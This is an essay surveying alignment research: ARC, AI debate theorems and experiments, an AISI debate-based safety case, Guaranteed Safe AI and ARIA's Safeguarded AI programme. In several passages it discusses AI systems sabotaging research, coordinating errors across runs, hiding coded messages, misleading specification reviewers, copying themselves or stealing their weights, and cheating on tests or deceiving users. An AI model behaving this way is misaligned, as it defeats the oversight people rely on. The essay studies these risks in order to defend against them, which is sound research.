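Christiano's overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is also about 20 to 30 per cent, but he calls the match partly a coincidence. When existing methods break down, people might still avoid a takeover by inventing something better or agreeing not to build the system. If they manage this half the time, and both figures are 25 per cent, then half of the total risk comes from cases where the methods could have worked but developers used them badly. Christiano counts this as one of the main arguments against spending his time on ARC.

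He gives several reasons for doing so anyway. If existing methods fail, he expects the world to have months or years, not decades, to find an alternative, and people will spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems will help, but he thinks their conceptual work may still look better than it is. He also doubts that researchers will learn much from watching the failure, since a model that hacks a company to earn a reward differs from one that would attack a government mainly in capability. He therefore thinks it makes sense to start on a backup plan now, and he considers ARC's the most promising.

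The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, to which he gives less than even odds. He sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, which he considers a great deal for one small organisation. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

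## Proofs about debate as a way to supervise stronger systems

Other theorists prove theorems about the procedure that trains a network, rather than explaining what happens inside it, as ARC wants to. Their main proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who won. Debate falls between proving that a system is safe and only testing it. The theorems describe what the judge can learn if the debaters play well and the judge meets certain conditions, and experiments can then test whether real models and people behave that way.

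### Halving a long computation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of everything relevant to both places, but each agent chose its statements knowing that the other would attack any weak one.

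Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which the judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve only fairly easy problems, though it can also check an answer that comes with a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Most theorists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could handle without the debaters, but nobody has proved it.

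To see how this works, suppose the question is how many whole numbers below 1,048,576 are prime. The answer is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026. She has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. If she puts the extra prime in the lower half every time except the last, the debate goes like this:

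| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | Below 524,288 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | Below 262,144 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 3 | Below 131,072 | 12,252 | 12,251 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 1 is prime. The judge has checked 20 additions and one number instead of more than a million numbers. Doubling the range adds one halving, so 10³⁰ numbers would need 100. The same method works for any long computation whose intermediate states are short enough to write down. Alice states the result halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that for any question debate can decide,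 the judge needs to look at only a tiny part of the transcript, and that part grows with the logarithm of the question's size.

All of this assumes that Bob can tell which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues gave their ideal debaters unlimited computing power. They wrote that whether debate is useful in practice depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle. In their own small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that had no other input. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

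### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found and fixed several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since.

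They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Standard tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number *X* and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range.

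A judge might learn to reject this particular trick, but people could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions in the study. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat this with other claims. If their answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false premise, but the debater doesn't know which one it is.

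The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. They concluded that debate can support only arguments that are small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This was a serious setback, because the original theorem had seemed to promise much more.

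### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by having Alice write down every step of her argument. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any flaw because he can go through the steps himself in roughly the time Alice took to produce them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of questions for people doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In principle, a few human judgements could therefore be enough to supervise an AI that drafts a very long contract.

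People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats human judgements as probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, estimating that 75 per cent of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

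Small errors in such estimates can add up, so the theorem limits how sensitive the final answer may be to them. If every human probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². For a fixed *K*, it doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step still takes about 20 million judgements. A practical version would have to use far fewer, with its own evidence that fewer are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the proof of a slightly different version of this theorem, with different constants, so an error in the derivation is unlikely.

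The main limitation of this repair is that Alice must be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. A strong model may reach a correct answer only through patterns learned from millions of examples, and it may be unable to write such an argument. The theorem also allows for people who disagree, but not for people who are consistently wrong about certain questions.

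### Betting on the other side's probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to short debates that follow a single branch of an argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find a false one. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then repeat the process on that subclaim. Alice gains or loses depending on how Bob's earlier probability compares with the one implied by his new estimates. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

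Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with five subclaims. One is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to guess, and would challenge a true subclaim four times out of five. In the newer kind, he gives each subclaim an 80 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 80 per cent is too low, she gains 0.2 in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, so on average her obfuscation gains her nothing.

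The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answers to her own subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect to gain against any Bob. Second, for every Alice, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who, on average, prevents her from gaining much from wrong answers. If these conditions almost always hold, and training reaches a point where neither side can improve by changing strategy, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

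*Stability* means that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being badly flawed, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4 per cent, even if the same mistake affects many studies. A conclusion that needs 1,000 subclaims to be true at once has a ρ of 1,000, so a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each could be enough to make it worthless.

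The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

Stability also affects how much training is needed. If an argument has ten levels with five subclaims at each split, random challenges would catch a single flaw about once in 10 million debates. With prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ¹⁰, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4. The amount of computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split. One factor in the bound is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

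An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a problem in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error. A larger remaining gap is that the theorem shows that a good Bob exists but not how to find him. The proof constructs him using the true answers, which nobody could obtain in a reasonable time, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob without those answers.

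Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether it is realistic to assume that there will be two equally able AIs and that one of them will be truthful. They study methods in which a single AI proves its answer to a judge. Computer scientists have had powerful methods of this kind since the early 1990s, but they require an exact mathematical description of the task, and nobody has one for human judgement. Other researchers have proved that no method of this kind can work for every computation that consults people.

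Chen and colleagues found a debate protocol that works if the answer would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements were wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. Suppose an answer stays the same unless more than 1 per cent of the judgements are wrong. If enough are wrong to change it, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. This condition is similar to stability, since both exclude arguments that depend on a single step.

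### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem about debate doesn't show that any particular AI is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what else a developer would have to show. A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for thinking a system will be safe where people plan to use it. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

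The sketch compares the AI's answers with those of an imaginary exhaustive debate, which would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each path. That would be far too expensive to run, so developers hope that ordinary debates give the same answers. The main premises are these:

| Premise | Kind | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play almost perfectly | Mathematical | A proof |
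| Their answers match an exhaustive debate, apart from small changes in probabilities | Mathematical | A proof for the chosen protocol |
| Those small changes don't affect the answers | Mixed | None yet |
| Training finds this way of playing | Mixed | Results for simpler games, and signs that training has levelled off |
| The models don't hold back good arguments in training | Empirical | No reliable method yet |
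| An exhaustive debate usually reaches the truth | Mixed | Theoretical arguments, and attempts to find exceptions |
| Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Empirical | Trial debates |
| The model that stands in for human judges copies them accurately | Empirical | Tests of whether it could deceive |
| The error rate stays low in use | Mixed | Continued training on new cases |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Mixed | Study of possible attacks, and a calculation |

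Only two of these ten premises are purely mathematical. The last premise shows how much the others matter. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 per cent, and needs 30 bad actions to sabotage the research. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But the theorem bounds only the average error rate. A system could behave perfectly in most runs, make 30 deliberate errors in another, and still meet the same average. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it had the worst possible effect, and rely on isolation and regular resets to stop the AI from coordinating its errors across runs.

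They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch also covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, and they expect this restriction to exclude the most dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for seeking to justify a finished system. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

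AISI funds outside research on some of these gaps through its Alignment Project. The project's research agenda, in AISI's *Learning Theory*, includes the questions of whether theorists can detect that training has stopped at a poor solution, how to keep the error rate low once a system is in use, and how to limit what the system can do when it still fails. Irving has since moved from AISI to Resolution, where some of this work may continue alongside the research on ideal agents.

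### Testing the assumptions

Experiments have tested some premises more than others. Buhl and colleagues report that debate made judges more accurate in several studies where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but that this benefit had not carried over to cases where they had little or no extra information. The latter cases are closer to supervising an AI that sees the same evidence as people but understands it better.

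*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, a gain that would be fairly unlikely if debate had no effect (*p* = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but with a *p*-value of 1.0 this rise is no evidence of a real effect. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve, which is a problem for the safety case because it relies on a model to stand in for human judges. Human judges were also still wrong about 42 per cent of the time after a debate.

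*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a narrower task, in which a weak judge uses a critic's arguments to decide how much to reward a proposed answer. It also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success in all four games fell as the AI became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses only questions on which two expert models disagree without being told to, which helps separate the effect of debate from the effect of assigning a model to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. It compares debate with a procedure in which the models try to settle the disagreement together.

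Researchers could test stability fairly directly by changing the probabilities of subclaims in real debates and seeing how often the conclusions change. The theorem also gives developers a way to check training, because Alice's average reward should fall below a known level if she often answers wrongly. But this works only if Bob plays about as well as the theorem allows. Developers could check this by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward then drops, the original training had not reached equilibrium. If it doesn't drop, that is some evidence that the training had reached equilibrium, but Bob might also be holding back.

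The hardest assumption to test is that people make few systematic mistakes when they judge the final step. Researchers can measure how often people make such mistakes in mathematics or on questions with known answers. But they need debate most for questions whose answers nobody knows, where they have nothing to compare the judgements with. Training also rewards debaters for convincing the judge, so it may lead them to claims that people reliably get wrong. In a proof about debate, human judgement is the standard of truth, so the proof can't show whether that judgement is right.

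## Proving that an AI's output meets a specification

Debate leaves the final verdict to a person, but some researchers would rather state mathematically, in advance, what is acceptable and have a computer check every plan, program or design that an AI produces. The AI could then be a neural network that nobody understands or trusts, because people would use its output only if it came with a valid proof that it met the specification.

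### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically what an output could cause. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

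Suppose an AI manages the electricity used by a cold store for vaccines, which spoil above 8 °C. The store is at 5 °C, and the AI proposes to turn off the cooling for three hours while electricity is expensive. According to the world model, the store warms by between 0.4 and 0.9 °C an hour without cooling, and the cooling fails to restart at most once in 10,000 times. If the cooling restarts, the store gets no warmer than 7.7 °C, so the verifier can prove that the plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling the vaccines. The verifier would reject a plan to turn off the cooling for four hours because the temperature could reach 8.6 °C, even though a typical rise of 0.6 °C an hour would bring it to only 7.4 °C.

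The guarantee has the general form

max(*M* ∈ *C*) P_M(*S* is violated within *n* steps | *a*) ≤ δ,

where *a* is the AI's output, *S* is the specification, *C* is the set of world models that the designers consider possible, and δ is the highest acceptable risk. The bound has to hold for the least favourable model in the set, much as an infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way. The model would list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier would check them all. They think that society should ideally choose the acceptable risk by collective deliberation. The choice matters because small risks add up. A 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling the vaccines each day comes to about 3.6 per cent over a year.

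The bound holds only within the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. After 1,000 steps, this minimum probability is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. People have to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because it cannot be derived by proof.

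Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She expects a monitor to catch some of the model's errors while the system runs. If somebody leaves the cold store's door open, the temperature might rise by 1.5 °C an hour and pass 8 °C before the three hours are up. But after one hour the monitor would read 6.5 °C, above the model's maximum of 5.9 °C, and it could hand control to an ordinary thermostat. The verifier then has to prove only that the thermostat could still save the vaccines if it took over at the next check, so even guarantees that cover short periods can be useful.

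An output that meets the specification might still hide something, such as a coded message to another AI. Ammann proposes asking for a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could convey 10 bits. Such a proof is possible for a puzzle with one answer, but the approach would be hard to apply to software because any long program has an enormous number of correct versions.

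Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had made a stronger claim the year before. In the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, they call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's). They point out that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. They want chips that won't run software without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines that won't fill orders without one. Neural networks look too messy to verify, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code for most of the software.

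If "controllable" means that a proof guarantees control, their claim is true almost by definition. The dispute is over whether anything less than a proof would be enough. The 2024 paper also argues that its approach is necessary for sufficiently dangerous systems, but it accepts a limit on the probability of harm, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro write about making harm impossible. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

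### Software with an exact specification

The best evidence for verification comes from software, particularly seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls the computer's memory and which programs can communicate, so one mistake in it can expose everything else. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code meets its specification.

| seL4 in 2009 | Approximate size or effort |
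|---|---|
| Code in C | 8,700 lines |
| Specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2 person-years |
| Proving it correct, including new tools | 20 person-years |

The proof was 23 times as long as the code and took about ten times as much work. The work was useful even before the proof was finished, because testing had found 16 faults in the C code and verification found another 144. But Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. Their proof also didn't cover leaks of secret information through how long a program takes to run.

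DARPA, the American military research agency, tested verified software against professional hackers in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. Researchers rebuilt parts of the software of a small drone and a helicopter, and the hackers tried to break in. In one test, the hackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera. They could crash that part, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, her research plan from May 2026, that the verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The researchers had verified the parts of the aircraft's software that kept the rest separated, but not all of it.

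These projects succeeded partly because people could say exactly what they wanted, for instance that the camera software must never write to the memory of the flight controls. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise think it is easy to specify that nobody can use a computer without valid credentials. But the specification may not capture the whole purpose. They mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". Proving that a lock opens only for the correct code doesn't make it secure if anyone can guess the code.

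### Specifying harm to people

Specifying that an AI must not harm people is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but neither is easy to formalise in general. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease that will kill 100 of them, and a drug would save all 100 but kill one person who would otherwise have lived. A rule against causing any death forbids the drug. A rule against causing more deaths than doing nothing allows it, but would also allow a drug that saved 100 people and killed 99 others. Most people would want a rule somewhere between these two, but they would disagree about where.

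Proving that a chatbot's advice is harmless is also difficult, because whether it harms someone can depend on almost any fact about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. In her reply to critics, Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for such proofs and doesn't recommend them for chatbots. She recommends them for systems that people already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Limiting proofs to these systems excludes much of what people now use AI for.

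An example from a forum discussion shows that even software can be hard to specify once it interacts with other systems. Suppose you want to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The program might do so through a series of requests that each looks harmless, so the proof would have to cover every other system the program could reach, including faults nobody has discovered. Omohundro replied to such objections that people should design systems to be verifiable, and that his aim was to make infrastructure safe against attack by AI. He would verify the database server, whose owner can say what it should do, and wouldn't need to predict everything the program might try.

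This is a good answer for databases, but it can't protect people or other living things, which nobody designed. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could also avoid verified infrastructure by building its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues that the approach will fail for most of the dangers that worry people, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of its landing computer for errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about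 50 to 40 per cent.

Ammann agrees that guarantees apply to a model, but she argues that a model can be useful without being exact. The cold store's model was useful because the true rate of warming fell within its range. She adds that any plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that this approach at least makes people write theirs down. Both points are right, but much of Dickson's objection remains. Someone still has to take measurements to find out whether 0.9 °C an hour is the limit, and the proof can't be more reliable than those measurements.

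Dickson also thinks that the greatest dangers are too complicated to model. He argues that being certain whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. No one has the data to start such a simulation either. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

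Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another participant doubted that someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze could work out the details of how it freezes. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that you couldn't tell from perfect physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

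Ammann's reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is more promising. She says you could show that a virus can't infect people without predicting how ill they would get. You could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would be safe to make. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it is far simpler than simulating a body.

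Proving that a DNA sequence won't help a virus enter human cells is still well beyond current science. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a proposal of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The specification would also miss sequences that are dangerous in other ways, such as one that encodes a toxin. Someone would have to think of each such danger and write a separate specification for it.

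Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine helps only if the machine in front of you matches the one the proof describes. The manufacturer might have made a mistake or added a back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help show that nobody had swapped the software, but people would still have to trust or inspect the factory that made the hardware.

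Some of Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than it fits Dalrymple. They write that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, which matters only if people can prove things about the physical world. Dalrymple's version allows for uncertainty and looks quite practical for the cold store. It is weakest where the possible harms are open-ended or an intelligent opponent is looking for gaps in the model, as is true of many of the worst dangers from AI.

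### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research agency. Dalrymple designed it, and the first version of its plan appeared in early 2024. He wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output before it can affect the world. ARIA would fund tools for writing models and proofs, the training of AI to use those tools, and trials in areas such as supply chains.

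In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of the AI training. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon learn most of the necessary skills, so a dedicated team would add much less. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and one colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

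ARIA later dropped a planned second round of trials in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. The smaller projects from the first round continued. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of the process. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

Her plan of May 2026 gives two reasons for the changes. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training AI into the tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can check only the systems people choose to put behind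 it, and anyone can run an openly available model without one.

None of these reasons was a failure of the proofs. But ARIA called off the larger physical trials before they began, so it has less evidence that such proofs work outside software. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. In its latest call for proposals, which closed in July 2026, it offered to fund some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today, and others to attack them. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. The idea follows on from HACMS, whose leader at DARPA, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

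### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", has also become much less worried about AI itself. In 2026 he explained his views in two published conversations. In one of them, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he tells Vals that he thinks language models that become superintelligent are unlikely to kill everyone. He puts the risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he still considers unacceptable.

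He had not been worried in 2012 either, because he expected highly intelligent systems to acquire good values. He changed his mind in 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and showed that a system could be superhuman at strategy without any wisdom. AlphaZero, a later program that learned board games from scratch, remains his example of a cold and amoral optimiser. He argues that language models are different because they absorb human writing before they learn to pursue goals. He thinks this puts them in the right "basin", a region from which further reflection and self-improvement will probably lead to good values, even though their present values are flawed.

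Part of davidad's evidence for this is a comparison of two models. He thinks that OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on rewards for answers that a computer can check, ended up further from good values than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from AI. But the models differ in many other ways, and two examples can't show which difference mattered. He also cites evidence from his direct investigation, which he calls "non-transferable". In *Dialogue*, his conversation with Alfour, he says that no existing benchmark is a good measure of what he has in mind. He believes that someone who has spent over 1,000 hours with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two.

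Dalrymple also says that his confidence came back because he talked to language models about the question, and admits that this should make some people very suspicious. Gabriel Alfour replies that he and others had expected this. He thinks that even clever people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that nothing protects them when it is a poor guide to the truth. He denies that either humans or language models have discovered a general concept of goodness. He finds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the wording, and that they regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that models often deceive users, but compares them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in an exam.

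Evidence that Dalrymple can't pass on gives other people little reason to share his confidence, because they can't check it. A system that had learned to seem wise in conversation would produce the same impression. His change of mind does show that people can support formal verification without thinking that AI is likely to be hostile. He now wants people to trust AI to mean well without trusting it to avoid mistakes, and he values proofs because they would catch its remaining errors and deceptions. He also wants well-meaning AI to rewrite all critical software in verified form as soon as possible, since openly available models are already nearly capable of dangerous attacks.

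### When AI writes the proofs

The effort that went into seL4 explains why few people verify software. This could change quickly if AI can write proofs with little human effort. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the best success rate on a standard set of automated proof problems rose from 26 to 63 per cent in one year. Many AI provers write in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

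A reader can rely on a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it, as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Unlike mathematicians, people who commission software usually don't know exactly what they want to prove. Success in mathematics therefore suggests that proofs will become easy to produce, but it gives little indication of who will write the specifications.

Proofs are also harder to cheat on than tests. A program can pass 100 tests by storing the 100 answers, whereas a proof has to cover every case. ARIA hopes AI companies will use its tools in training for this reason. But an AI can still satisfy the letter of a specification without doing what people intended. For example, a firewall that blocks every message meets the specification that no unauthorised message gets through. Somebody has to add that authorised messages must get through, and how soon,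 because the proof covers only the requirements in the specification.

Ammann writes in her plan that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to read these carefully, and they may be long. The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its code. If specifications grew in proportion to code, a system 1,000 times as large would need one with 4.9 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 14 working years to review it. Specifications may not grow that fast, since a short rule can sometimes govern a large system, but people will probably want AI to help them write and review long ones.

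Ammann wants tools that point out hidden assumptions and odd cases to human reviewers. Tegmark and Omohundro would also keep specifications under human control, with help from AI. An AI that wanted to mislead its reviewers could do so most easily through the specification, because the proof checker can't detect that an important requirement is missing. In her earlier reply to critics, Ammann opposed fully automating the world models for a similar reason.

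A proof that an AI's output meets a specification doesn't cover anything else the AI does. Suppose an AI writes a firewall, and a proof checker confirms a proof that the firewall meets its specification. The firewall will then work as specified even if the AI was hostile. But if the AI had internet access while it was working, it could have copied itself to another computer and still delivered a correct firewall.

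Under the original plan for gatekeepers, an AI could affect the world only through outputs that had passed a check, so proofs about its outputs would have limited everything it could do. Most companies give their AI agents far more freedom, because that freedom makes the agents more useful. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written by AI, but says that it can't replace work on AI safety and that developers who offered it instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete.

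Verified software that kept a dangerous AI from breaking into power stations or stealing its own weights would leave it fewer ways to do harm, whatever its goals. The AI could still persuade people, earn money or do bad research on purpose. ARIA's programme also depends on AI that does what people ask. Ammann assumes in her plan that nobody will have to trust AI agents blindly, but she concedes that how much the agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She says it is an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

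## The case for getting there by incremental progress

Developers can partly measure whether their models stay steerable, and during 2025 the measurements improved. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had feared the opposite. AI companies were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and several models that had gone through a lot of it cheated on programming tests or deceived their users. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about it for his colleagues. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, in which he admits that the memo aged badly and says he has never been more optimistic. His argument has four premises:

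1. AI systems improve in steps small enough for developers to learn from each one.
2. Developers can see the failures and repair them.
3. Developers can measure much of what matters for alignment.
4. People don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work.

If all four are true, people may never need to write down what alignment is. They would need tests good enough for the next step, and eventually an AI that can write better tests.

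### Finding a failure and repairing it

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the work on heavy-tailed rewards, accepts the first two premises. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He rejects the claim that people get only one critical try. He thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because each needs a lot of capital, improves fairly slowly during training, and follows a very smooth trend. On this view, developers can fail many times and learn from their failures.

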